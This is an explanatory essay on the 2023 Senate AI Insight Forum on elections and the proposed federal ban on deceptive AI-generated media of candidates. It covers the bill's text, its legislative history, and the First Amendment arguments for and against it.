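# The Senate AI Insight Forum on elections and the dispute over banning political deepfakes

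## The forum of 8 November 2023 and the disagreement in the room

The AI Insight Forum on elections and democracy was a private meeting between US senators and 18 invited experts on 8 November 2023. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, called it to work out how artificial intelligence might affect the 2024 elections and what Congress should do about it. The Senate already had before it the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban deceptive AI-generated media of candidates for federal office. Its sponsors fear that voters will not know whether they are watching the real candidate. Civil-liberties groups argue that such a ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and challengers have since made the same argument in court against similar state laws.

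The meeting was the fifth of nine forums that Schumer ran that autumn with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The forums took the place of ordinary hearings, at which senators question witnesses in public. Axios listed the meeting for 10:30 to 12:30. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that he and Rounds would lead an hour on the risks to elections, then he and Young would lead an hour on how AI might improve democratic institutions. Heinrich could not attend. Because the session was private, outsiders know it only from Schumer's opening and closing remarks, participants' written statements, and what people told reporters.

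*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), journalist Gabby Miller's running account of the series for the news site Tech Policy Press, lists everyone who took part. Michigan's secretary of state Jocelyn Benson, Utah's lieutenant governor Deidre Henderson and Amy Cohen of the National Association of State Election Directors came from election administration. Microsoft, Meta, Google and Adobe each sent someone. Damon Hewitt, Melanie Campbell and Yael Eisenstat represented civil-rights organisations, and Lawrence Norden represented the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that works on voting. Alex Stamos of Stanford, Jessica Brandt of the Brookings Institution, Ben Ginsberg of the Hoover Institution and Kara Frederick of the conservative Heritage Foundation came from universities and think tanks. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, also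 attended. The other two participants came from groups that put free speech or free markets first: Ari Cohn, free speech counsel at TechFreedom, who considers a ban unconstitutional, and Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute.

### The terms of the dispute

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Legislators have mostly considered two responses to political deepfakes. A ban forbids people to distribute certain deepfakes, even if they are labelled. A labelling rule lets people distribute AI-made political content if they label it as AI-made.

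Either kind of rule must comply with the First Amendment. A content-based law applies to speech because of its message. A ban on using loudspeakers to criticise the mayor is content-based, while a ban on all loudspeakers after ten at night is not. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, upholding them only if they serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Narrow tailoring requires that a law restrict no more speech than its purpose needs.

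Courts can also strike down a law for overbreadth or vagueness. An overbroad law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it may forbid, as a ban on deepfakes might if it also covered obvious parody. A vague law leaves people unsure what is forbidden. A ban on "misleading" videos, for example, might leave a campaign guessing how misleading a video must be, and to whom. Labelling rules face a separate objection, compelled speech, because the government is forcing speakers to add words they did not choose.

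### Robocalls and the reach of existing law

Hewitt, who leads the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, based his case on a lawsuit over automated phone calls. In the weeks before the 2020 election, two right-wing activists, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, sent 85,000 of these calls, largely to Black Americans, to discourage them from voting by mail. The calls falsely warned that a mail voter's details would go into a public database that police would use to execute warrants, credit card companies to collect debts and health officials to force vaccinations.

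According to Hewitt (2023), in *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt*, the pair hired a voice actor for a few hundred dollars and paid $1,000 to place the calls, just over a cent each. They targeted "historically Black" zip codes and claimed to be calling from a civil-rights organisation. A federal court ordered them to stop, and later ruled that they had violated the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act.

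Hewitt worried that AI would give the same scheme better tools. He wrote that data brokers already sell lists of individuals for as little as eight cents a name, and that AI could refine and test those lists, which would replace zip codes as a stand-in for race. It could also write and record the message in many languages almost instantly, in the cloned voice of someone the listener trusts. A false call on election day saying that a polling place has lost power and voting has moved to the next day might mislead voters before anyone could correct it.

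Huddleston drew a different conclusion about the same kind of conduct. She told Miller that voter intimidation involves "a bad actor using a technology to do the act", and that the laws against the act remained in force after AI arrived. In *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston* (2023), she asked legislators to determine where the harm occurs and whether existing law already addresses it before they regulate. She also wanted them to consider the harmless uses that a broad law would burden, such as translating or captioning election material, or cleaning up a shot in a campaign ad.

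The robocall case gives her a good deal of support. The court needed no AI statute to find Burkman and Wohl liable, and its reasoning did not depend on how they had produced the recording. Hewitt's best answer is that redress after the fact is "woefully insufficient" when disinformation has materially affected an election. This judgment came more than two years after the vote, too late to help the people who stayed home. That delay is a reason for faster remedies and for duties on the companies that build the tools, but not for a ban on candidate deepfakes. Such a ban would not have covered these calls, which used a human actor and impersonated no candidate. Instead of a ban, Hewitt asked for a rule against discrimination by algorithms, testing of AI systems before and after release, a duty of care backed by liability, transparency, and limits on the use of personal data.

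Huddleston's argument is strongest for lies about voting, where a court had just applied existing law. But her statement cites no law that would cover a fake recording that misrepresents what a candidate said.

Several others in the room thought AI would make old problems worse without creating new ones. *AI Forum statement by Michael Chertoff* (2023) recalled that false accusations of crime had filled the presidential election of 1800. *Statement of Jessica Brandt* (2023) went further and expressed doubt that AI would add much to a robocall with false polling instructions, because simpler audio would probably work as well. Burkman and Wohl's use of a hired actor tends to support her view. Brandt saw more novelty in calls that could hold a conversation and adjust their replies to the voter's concerns. After the 2024 election, the Brennan Center concluded that the worst-case scenarios had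 not happened, though AI had played a role that few could have imagined two years before.

### What a label can do

Labels had more support at the forum than any other remedy, and their supporters differed politically. In *Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*, Norden (2023) asked Congress to make campaigns, political action committees and other paid advertisers label AI-generated images, video and audio that depict candidates or events "in substantially misleading ways". He also wanted a notice on some AI-written material, such as messages from a campaign chatbot to voters. The only prohibition he proposed was a law against knowingly spreading false information about how, when and where to vote, with the intent to stop people voting. Frederick, who was on the political right and wrote in a personal capacity, recommended "appropriate transparency" in campaigns through labels and watermarks, which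 are marks in or on a file that show where it came from. She also wanted tools to detect disinformation and the open release of some AI models so that outsiders could look for possible abuses. Neither Norden nor Frederick asked for a ban on candidate deepfakes.

Huddleston objected that a labelling rule covering any political content that uses AI would be too broad, because automatic captions on a campaign video, an image filter or a GIF could trigger the warning. Voters who see the notice on everything will stop reading it. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers all use of AI, but much less of one for Norden's, which applies only to substantially misleading depictions. However, his narrower wording requires somebody to decide what counts as substantially misleading, so the objection about vagueness applies again.

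Other participants doubted labels for a more practical reason. Cohen had no view on whether watermarking was technically feasible, but thought it would achieve little unless ordinary people could read the mark without special knowledge. She noted that misinformed people were still sharing widely debunked images of earlier elections, so debunking an image does not reliably stop it spreading. Audio worried her most, because listeners cannot check it for visual clues such as an odd background or the wrong number of fingers.

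Eisenstat, who ran the Anti-Defamation League's technology centre, told Miller that labelling AI-generated images does not stop the harm once people start sharing them online. Reporters at the Australian outlet Crikey had recently found Adobe selling AI-generated images of the war between Israel and Hamas, which it had labelled as synthetic when it licensed them. Adobe's head of content authenticity was also at the forum. In *Written Statement*, Eisenstat (2023) still called disclosure crucial, but she also wanted Congress to require transparency reports from AI developers and to explore requiring risk assessments before release.

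In *Written Statement from Michigan Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson*, Benson (2023) said little about candidate impersonation and campaign advertising, explaining that earlier forums had touched on them. She concentrated instead on the people who run elections. She expected false messages tailored to a single precinct, such as a text about long lines or a post saying that flooding had moved a polling place. She asked the Senate to consider tougher sentences for people who use AI to commit existing crimes against voting rights. She wanted it made clear that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect companies when their own AI models produce harmful content. She also sought protection for election workers against harassment, legal limits on the use of AI to purge voter rolls, and federal money for cybersecurity.

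Benson's silence on candidate deepfakes does not mean she opposed regulating them. A week before the forum, she had welcomed state bills on AI in campaign communications, in the Michigan Secretary of State's *Secretary Benson statement on House passage of legislation to improve election security* (2023).

### Company promises and the case for a statute

On the day of the forum, Meta announced that it would require advertisers to disclose when they had used AI to create or alter political ads on its platforms. The day before, Microsoft had announced that it would help politicians deal with deepfakes and make authoritative election information more prominent in Bing, its search engine. It also endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Google had already decided to require disclosure of AI in election ads. Huddleston took this as a sign that the market was developing norms by itself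 and could adjust them faster than a legislature.

Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the bill's lead sponsor and chair of the committee that oversees federal elections, welcomed the announcements but said "we can't just rely on voluntary steps". Eisenstat had seen this problem first-hand at Facebook, where in 2018 her team devised a plan to scan political ads for false information about voting before that year's midterm elections. By her account, senior managers refused to approve it partly because it did not "scale globally". One former employee's account proves little about the industry, but it illustrates the weakness of voluntary measures, which last only as long as the company wants them.

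Klobuchar told reporters that Microsoft, Meta and Google had endorsed her legislation during the forum, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer artificial intelligence forums address elections and privacy*. But the article describes the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act as a disclaimer requirement, which was the substance of a separate Klobuchar bill, so it is unclear whether the companies had backed the ban or the disclaimer bill. When she listed the ban's corporate supporters in the Senate the following July, she named OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, but not Meta or Google.

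### Guardrails or consensus

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said the aim of the forum had been to understand the problem better, not to find "a single solution". He concluded that AI threatened elections if left unchecked but could also strengthen democratic institutions, that both parties and the private sector would have to "create and enforce guardrails", and that time was short. He did not say whether these guardrails should be bans, labelling rules or companies' terms of service. He also did not mention Klobuchar's two bills, which he had praised in his opening remarks.

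Klobuchar gave a firmer account in a Senate speech on 31 July 2024, saying the forum had heard "consensus that Federal legislation is necessary" (Congressional Record, 2024). She said the consensus extended to disclaimers on certain ads and to taking down others that impersonate a candidate to mislead voters.

The written statements support the first part of her account better than the rest. Hewitt, Norden, Benson and Eisenstat all wanted Congress to legislate, though on quite different things. Norden's statement also supports her on disclaimers. Frederick's does so less clearly, because it favours labels without saying that a statute should require them. Almost nothing in the statements supports taking material down. Masterson (2023) came closest in *Protecting Elections and Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of AI*, writing for Microsoft that candidates "should have recourse" if someone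 maliciously fakes their likeness to deceive the public. These six participants and Huddleston, Cohen and Brandt all set out what they wanted in their statements, but none of the nine mentions the bill.

People may have gone further aloud than they did in writing, but the guest list makes a consensus for a ban hard to believe. Huddleston had come to warn against new regulation, Cohn worked for a group opposed to bans of this kind, and Cohen's association takes no position on legislation and considers political advertising outside its business. The senators did not agree either. Schumer had opened the forum by crediting Klobuchar's work "alongside Ranking Member Fischer", meaning Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the senior Republican on Klobuchar's committee. But Fischer blocked the bill on the same day that Klobuchar spoke of consensus.

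The four organisers published their own account of the series in May 2024. The Senate AI Working Group's policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists elections and democracy among the nine forum topics and acknowledges both disagreement and consensus among the more than 150 experts the senators had heard. It describes the forums as groundwork to help the Senate better understand its policy choices. Committees would handle the legislation, and after the roadmap came out Schumer urged their chairs to send bills to the full Senate, including measures to "counter deepfakes", as the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs* records. Klobuchar's committee approved the proposed ban that May.

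## What the bill would forbid, and how far it got

The version that Klobuchar's committee approved in May 2024 never reached a vote in the full Senate. Its sponsors reintroduced the same text in March 2025 as S. 1213, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025). The bill would add Section 325 to the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, the main federal law on campaign money.

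### What counts as a deceptive fake

The ban applies only to an image, audio clip or video produced by AI that uses machine learning or computing techniques "of similar or greater complexity". The AI must have altered a recording or generated a new one, and the result must appear authentic.

The second requirement is met if a reasonable person, given the material's quality and where it appeared, would understand it in either of two ways. The person might get a "fundamentally different" impression of someone's appearance, speech or conduct than the unaltered original would have given. This test suits an edited recording, such as a real speech with one sentence replaced. Or the person might believe that the material accurately shows someone doing or saying something they never did or said. This test suits a wholly fabricated recording, which has no original to compare it with.

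So a campaign can use AI to brighten a photograph without breaking the rule, and it can publish an obvious cartoon because the cartoon does not appear authentic. The bill has no exemption for labelled material, but a prominent label might still keep a video from breaking the rule by stopping a reasonable person from believing it, though faint type in one corner might not be enough.

The bill defines "deceptive" AI-generated media but would forbid distributing "materially deceptive" media, and it doesn't define "materially." A court might take the word to mean that the deception must be serious enough to affect a voter's decision, or it might decide that the word adds nothing to the definition.

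### The prohibition and its exemptions

The ban would apply to any person or organisation, not just campaigns. It would cover fakes of candidates for federal office and fakes used in a "Federal election activity", which for this purpose means a public communication that refers to a federal candidate and supports or attacks a candidate for that office, under the definitions in the U.S. Code (2016). A campaign ad with a fabricated endorsement from a singer could therefore break the rule, even though the singer is not a candidate.

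The ban applies only if the distributor acts "knowingly" and aims to influence an election or raise money. "Knowingly" most naturally means knowing that the material is fake, which would protect someone who shares a deepfake believing it to be real, but the bill does not make this explicit. Nobody has to prove that the fake hurt the candidate, and the candidate's consent is no defence. A candidate who used AI to make herself appear to speak fluent Spanish in an ad might therefore meet every element of the ban.

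The heading of the bill's main section contains the words "prior to election", but the text doesn't specify how many days. Minnesota's ban covers the 90 days before an election, according to Klobuchar's Senate remarks in the Congressional Record. Her bill would apply even to a fake posted years before the election it was meant to influence.

The bill exempts news organisations under certain conditions. Broadcasters and streaming services may show a fake in a genuine news programme if they clearly acknowledge questions about its authenticity. Newspapers, magazines and online publications must state that the material does not accurately represent what the candidate said or did. If nobody had yet authenticated or debunked a leaked recording, a television station could air it with a warning that it may be fake, but a newspaper that posted the audio would have to call it false to be sure of the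 exemption. The recording might then turn out to be real.

The print exemption also requires a publication to appear regularly and carry general-interest news and commentary, so a specialist newsletter or an occasional blogger might not qualify. The broadcast exemption does not cover paid advertisements.

The last exemption covers media that "constitutes satire or parody", but the bill defines neither term. Much obvious parody would escape the ban anyway, because a reasonable person would not believe it. The exemption matters most for parody that some viewers mistake for the real thing, which is also the kind people are most likely to disagree about calling parody.

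### Who could enforce the ban

A candidate who appears in a fake or is its subject could ask a federal court for an injunction to stop its distribution, and the court would have to give the case priority. The candidate could also sue for damages. Only these candidates could sue, so the singer in the fabricated endorsement could not. The court could make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which might deter weak claims and weak defences. The candidate would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

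The bill's sponsors have described it as a way to get deepfakes removed. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2023), said it would let candidates have content taken down, and Klobuchar told the Senate that technology companies wanted to be able to point to a law requiring removal. But the bill contains no takedown procedure or deadline for platforms, and it does not amend Section 230. A platform hosting a user's video would break the rule only if it knowingly distributed the fake to influence an election or raise money, which few platforms do. A candidate's surest route would be a court order against the person who posted the video, although the platform might then choose to remove it.

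The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees federal campaign finance, could probably enforce the ban too. Section 325 would become part of the Federal Election Campaign Act, and the commission has exclusive jurisdiction over civil enforcement of that Act, according to the U.S. Code's *Federal Election Commission*. The drafters do not explain how this would fit with the candidate's new right to sue. The commission needs four votes to bring a case, and no party may hold more than three of its six seats, so one party's commissioners could not bring a case on their own.

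The commission has had too few members to bring a case since the spring of 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported on 2 December that it had two commissioners, both Democrats, and a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them approaching the five-year time limit. The Senate Rules Committee had just advanced two Republican nominees, whose confirmation would bring the commission to four members. Until they are confirmed, a candidate's own lawsuit would be the only working civil remedy.

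### What the committee changed in 2024

The U.S. Senate's original *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023) covered products of "artificial intelligence or machine learning". The committee narrowed this to AI that uses machine learning, which on its face excludes older software that follows hand-written rules. But the committee also added a phrase covering techniques of similar or greater complexity, which restores some of the original breadth.

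It also replaced "with the intent to" influence an election with "for the purpose of" influencing one. The two phrases mean much the same, but because the sentence was rearranged, a court could read the purpose requirement as applying only to fakes of candidates. In the original, the intent requirement clearly applied to fakes used in election activity as well.

Dropping the defamation clause made more difference. The 2023 text treated every violation as defamation per se, a statement so damaging that the law generally presumes harm to the victim's reputation. Even a deepfake that flattered a candidate, or showed them saying something invented but unremarkable, would have counted as defamatory. The revised bill leaves defamation law unchanged.

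### Three test cases

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A Democratic operative working for a rival candidate admitted commissioning the calls, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*. This is the easiest case for the bill because Biden was a candidate, listeners had reason to believe they were hearing him, and the message was about whether to vote.

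The operative, Steve Kramer, faced state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, not for faking Biden's voice.

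The bill would have ruled out part of that defence, because federal campaign law counts a primary in which voters express a preference among presidential candidates as an election. Kramer also said he wanted to warn people about AI, and he could have repeated this to deny that he meant to influence the vote. The outcome weakens the argument that existing law is enough. However, the bill would have allowed Biden, but not the voters, to sue, and the calls went out two days before the primary, too late for an injunction to prevent much of the harm.

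The parody that Christopher Kohls made in July 2024 is a harder case. It was a mock campaign ad that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire", and Elon Musk shared it with his followers on X. Klobuchar told the Senate that the video was a parody and would not fall under the ban. She still wanted it to carry a disclaimer, because people who heard only a few sentences might think Harris was really speaking.

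Her worry shows why the exemption is needed. If some viewers believe the voice is real, the reasonable-person test may not protect the video, and Kohls would have to rely on the exemption for parody. Klobuchar's reading is probably right, since a real candidate would be unlikely to describe herself that way. But a senator's opinion does not bind a judge, so Kohls could not be certain until a court ruled. A viewer could also post ten plausible seconds of the video alone, and a court might well judge that excerpt differently from the whole.

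The third case involves real words in a fabricated recording. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, posted a video of an AI-generated Schumer saying "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this about the government shutdown to a news outlet, but not on camera. The video carried a small notice that AI had generated it.

Schumer was not up for re-election until 2028, but he could still count as a candidate. Under federal law, a person seeking office becomes a candidate once they have raised or spent more than $5,000, however distant the election. A senator already raising money for another term would normally pass that test.

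Whether the video was deceptive is less clear. The bill covers a false depiction of "any appearance, speech, or expressive conduct", so a fabricated smile or tone of voice could be enough even when the quotation is accurate. On that reading, an ad in which a cloned voice reads a candidate's own social media posts might also be illegal. A court could hold that accurate words are not "materially" deceptive, or that the invented delivery misled voters about how Schumer felt about the shutdown, and the bill gives little guidance on which is more likely.

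### From introduction to the Senate floor

Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons and Collins introduced the bill on 12 September 2023, and Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, joined them later. The Rules Committee approved it nine to two on 15 May 2024. The official tally left out several absent Republicans who voted no by proxy, so it understates the opposition. No Republican on the committee supported the bill, although two of its sponsors were Republicans.

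Fischer told the committee that the bill burdened speech, defined AI too vaguely and would override state law. Her last point has some merit for federal races, because the ban would become part of the Federal Election Campaign Act, which already overrides state law on federal elections. States could still regulate deepfakes of candidates for governor or mayor.

On 31 July 2024 Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Fischer objected. She said the bill recycled parts of the For the People Act, a failed Democratic elections bill, and used vague terms that would discourage protected speech. She also said it would prohibit political ads with AI-generated audio or visuals, including those made with commonly used editing programs.

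That last claim overstates the ban, which applies only when the result would deceive a reasonable person. Her complaint about vagueness is stronger, because the bill defines neither "materially" nor the parody exemption. Klobuchar responded that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted the bill narrowly and that Hawley would never have supported anything radical or too broad, but she did not defend particular words.

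She then asked for consent to pass S. 3875, the U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024), a labelling bill she had written with the Republican Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. It would require a statement on political ads whose images, audio or video were substantially generated by AI. Klobuchar said the bill did not cover minor uses such as cropping and colour editing, and that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. She hoped Fischer might accept "at least" this bill in the autumn.

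Fischer objected to it as well. She compared it to the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, two earlier proposals on political advertising and spending, which she said had failed because they put new federal burdens on speech. She said she would welcome "a thoughtful policy proposal" on deepfakes but did not offer one. Her second objection suggests that replacing the ban with labels would not have won over Republican leaders. It also sets her apart from Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, which had already passed labelling rules.

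Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The five senators reintroduced the ban on 31 March 2025. It went to the Rules Committee, which had not sent it to the full Senate by early December 2026. House Democrats led by Joseph Morelle of New York have revived the labelling rule as H.R. 9922, the *AI Transparency in Elections Act*.

The bill will expire again when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 54 Senate seats (Greenwood, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and this one is losing two sponsors. Klobuchar is leaving to become governor of Minnesota (CBS News, *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor*, 2026). Collins lost her seat (CBS News, *Troy Jackson wins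 Maine 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats*, 2026), which leaves Hawley as the only Republican sponsor.

### The AI Ads Act

On 27 July 2026 two California Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, announced the *AI Ads Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would expand an existing rule against fraud instead of creating a new offence for deepfakes.

That rule, set out in the U.S. Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021), forbids federal candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. A separate part forbids anyone from pretending to speak for a candidate or party in order to raise money. The AI Ads Act would extend the first part to everyone and remove the requirement of damage. It would also forbid pretending to speak for political committees and organisations,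 including fictitious ones, and state that both parts cover content made wholly or partly with AI.

The Act's mention of AI would change less than its name suggests. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the FEC already considers the existing rule to apply whatever technology the impostor uses. The larger change would be to extend the rule to everyone, and it would cover a forged letter as well as a deepfake.

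The Act would probably cover less than the ban in the same three cases. The New Hampshire robocall fits it well because the caller pretended to be Biden. The Schumer video probably does not, since the Republican committee posted it under its own name and did not claim to speak for him. Kohls's parody would fall outside the Act if a court found no fraud in it, but he could not rely on a satire exemption. The Act would give candidates no new right to sue, which leaves civil enforcement to the FEC.

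Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), lists Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Campaign Legal Center among the bill's supporters. WSJ Free Expression's *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine* collects criticism of the bill. Jake Morabito of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model state laws, said the bill could in theory cover virtually all campaign material made with digital tools. His claim is hard to reconcile with the text, under which a violation still requires that someone "fraudulently misrepresent" whom they speak for.

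Alex Sharpe of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, argued that the damage requirement had helped keep the rule tied to fraud. Removing it would widen the rule, but the part on fundraising already works without it, and both parts would still include the word "fraudulently."

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, warned that the Act could violate the First Amendment if it covered satire in which AI actors impersonate candidates. The Act's supporters reply that it targets fraud, not satire. The text better supports their reading, though a satire exemption like the one in Klobuchar's bill would make this explicit.

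## The First Amendment objection, premise by premise

Coleman's organisation had helped make a fuller case against Klobuchar's ban two years earlier. On 14 May 2024, the day before the Rules Committee voted, it joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the California Policy Center and TechFreedom in a letter calling the ban "obviously unconstitutional". The letter (TechFreedom, 2024) repeats many of the points TechFreedom's Ari Cohn had made to the committee the previous September.

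The groups argue that the First Amendment protects false political speech, so a ban on some of it must pass strict scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the ban can stand only if the government proves that deepfakes are a real problem, that the ban restricts no more speech than necessary, and that answering the fakes would not be enough.

### False political speech is generally protected

The main precedent is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he was a retired marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to claim a military decoration falsely. The Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three, but the six justices did not agree on the reason.

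In an opinion reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of them that false statements are not a general exception to the First Amendment. The government can punish fraud and defamation, but these involve a recognised legal harm as well as a falsehood. Fraud typically requires that a victim relied on a lie about something important and was injured as a result. Defamation requires harm to someone's reputation, and public officials can win damages only if the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The Stolen Valor Act required no harm. Kennedy feared that upholding it would let the government compile a list of subjects on which lying was a crime.

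Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a less strict test called intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law harms speech out of proportion to its benefits. He thought that lies about easily checked facts needed less protection than false claims about subjects such as history or religion. But the Act applied even to bar-room boasting and lies told within a family, and he thought Congress could write a narrower law. Congress did so in 2013 with a new Act that covers people who lie about their military service to obtain money, property or other tangible benefits, according to Hudson's *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*.

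In *AI and the Future of our Elections*, Cohn (2023) argued that the proposed ban goes well beyond fraud and defamation. It would apply even if nobody relied on the deepfake or suffered any harm, and a candidate could violate it with a flattering deepfake of himself.

The ban's defenders reply that a deepfake counterfeits the candidate's own speech, which makes it more than a false claim about the candidate. Loewenstein's 2024 law review article, *Make America Fake Again*, takes this idea from the legal scholar Rebecca Green, who proposed a law against "counterfeit campaign speech" whether or not AI produced it. Loewenstein compares political deepfakes to impersonating a public official, which the government may punish because it damages trust in government. Stewart and Littau note in *The Right to Lie with AI* that courts have kept upholding impersonation convictions since *Alvarez*, including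 one for posing as a US marshal.

The comparison fits the New Hampshire robocall well, since the caller used Biden's apparent authority to tell voters to stay home. It also partly answers Kennedy's fear, because a judge would have to decide only whether the candidate said the words, not whether they were true. But laws against impersonating officials protect the work of government, and a candidate may not hold office.

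A recent ruling makes it even harder to argue that deepfakes are unprotected. Minnesota forbids people, within 60 days of an election, to spread information they know is materially false in order to stop others voting. The state argued that such speech was unprotected because it caused a recognised harm, the loss of a vote. A three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six nearby states, rejected this argument in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026). It accepted that misleading voters can do serious harm, but found no historical tradition of leaving false statements about voting unprotected. It also distinguished the law from a ban on fraud, because the law applies even if nobody acts on the lie. Klobuchar's ban also applies whether or not anyone acts on the deepfake. The counterfeiting argument is therefore more likely to help justify a narrow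 ban than to take deepfakes outside the First Amendment.

### A ban has to pass strict scrutiny

A judge would have to look at what a video shows to know whether the bill covers it. This makes the ban content-based, and content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny.

The best argument for a milder test comes from Breyer's opinion, since people can usually check whether a candidate said a particular sentence. Cohn replied that supporters want a ban because deepfakes are hard to detect, which makes them harder to verify. But detecting a fake is different from verifying it. A viewer may be unable to spot one even though its maker knows it is fake and the candidate can show that she was somewhere else.

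Intermediate scrutiny still looks unlikely, because Breyer was not considering an election law. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), state officials relied on his opinion to defend a Minnesota law against knowingly or recklessly false claims about ballot questions in paid advertising and campaign material. The Eighth Circuit held that false political speech gets strict scrutiny. It repeated this in 2026 and added that even Breyer's approach would lead to the same test. Loewenstein also defends the ban on the assumption that it must meet strict scrutiny.

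The six groups go further and call the bill a prior restraint, a restriction imposed on speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. But the label is wrong for the bill as a whole. Any law that punishes speech, including defamation law, states in advance what it forbids. A candidate who sues for damages over a video that voters have already seen is seeking a penalty after the fact.

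The groups have a stronger argument against injunctions, which the bill also allows. Minnesota's law on lies about voting lets officials and injured people ask a judge to "prevent or restrain" a violation, and the Eighth Circuit called this "a prior restraint of the worst kind". A judge needed only a "reasonable basis to believe" that someone intended to break the law. The order could last indefinitely, and the election might be over before the speaker could get it lifted.

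The proposed federal ban is more demanding because a candidate would need clear and convincing evidence. Stewart and Littau also point out that courts have allowed injunctions requiring a speaker to take down a statement after a final judgment that it was defamatory. An order to take down one video after a full trial might survive on the same reasoning. However, a candidate facing a deepfake in the last week of a campaign needs an order within days, and courts are most likely to strike down an order issued that quickly. The claim for damages might still survive without the injunction. The Eighth Circuit expressed no opinion on the other penalties in Minnesota's law.

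### The government must prove a real problem

Under strict scrutiny, the government must identify "an actual problem in need of solving" and show a direct causal link between its restriction and the harm it wants to prevent. The Supreme Court used this test in 2011 to strike down a law on violent video games.

Minnesota's officials tried to avoid this burden in *281 Care Committee*. They argued that common sense shows false advertising can change votes, and that the secret ballot makes the effect hard to measure. The judges dismissed this as conjecture. That is a severe rule for election law, because the clearest proof of harm might be an election that a lie had already decided. But researchers can test whether a deepfake fools people or changes their opinion of a candidate without seeing anyone's ballot.

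TechFreedom and the other groups cited a 2021 paper by Soubhik Barari and colleagues, *Political Deepfakes Are As Credible As Other Fake Media And (Sometimes) Real Media*, and concluded that deepfakes are not significantly more credible, persuasive or emotionally manipulative than deceptive media made without AI. They also cited a 2023 review by Scott Babwah Brennen and Matt Perault, which found that misinformation and political advertising in general have fairly small persuasive effects.

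This evidence is weaker than the groups suggest. If deepfakes are as credible as other fakes, they can still deceive people, so the finding counts more against singling out AI than against regulating deception. A small average effect could also decide a close race. And AI video and audio have improved greatly since 2021, so the experiment is a poor guide to how convincing current deepfakes are.

The defenders' evidence is also limited. Loewenstein cites a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, which found that people could not tell AI-generated faces from real ones and rated the AI-generated ones more trustworthy. But judging a face is different from believing that a familiar politician has said something out of character. Cohn expected polarised voters to distrust material that attacked their own candidate and to vote as they had planned.

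The election record favoured the critics when they wrote. They argued that AI had not significantly affected elections in the United States or abroad, and that journalists and campaigns had quickly exposed nearly every notable political deepfake. Loewenstein conceded that deepfake advertisements had "seemingly not yet influenced an election". The Brennan Center later found that the worst predictions for 2024 had not come true, which also supports the critics, though it does not rule out that some voters were deceived.

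Loewenstein also describes a harm that would not appear in election results. If voters know any recording might be fake, a politician can dismiss genuine footage, and people may stop trusting what they see. This harm is plausible but an awkward basis for a ban. A ban would largely fail to reach foreign propagandists, and Cohn suggested that voters who believed deepfakes were illegal might be less prepared for the ones that got through.

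### The ban covers too much speech and too little

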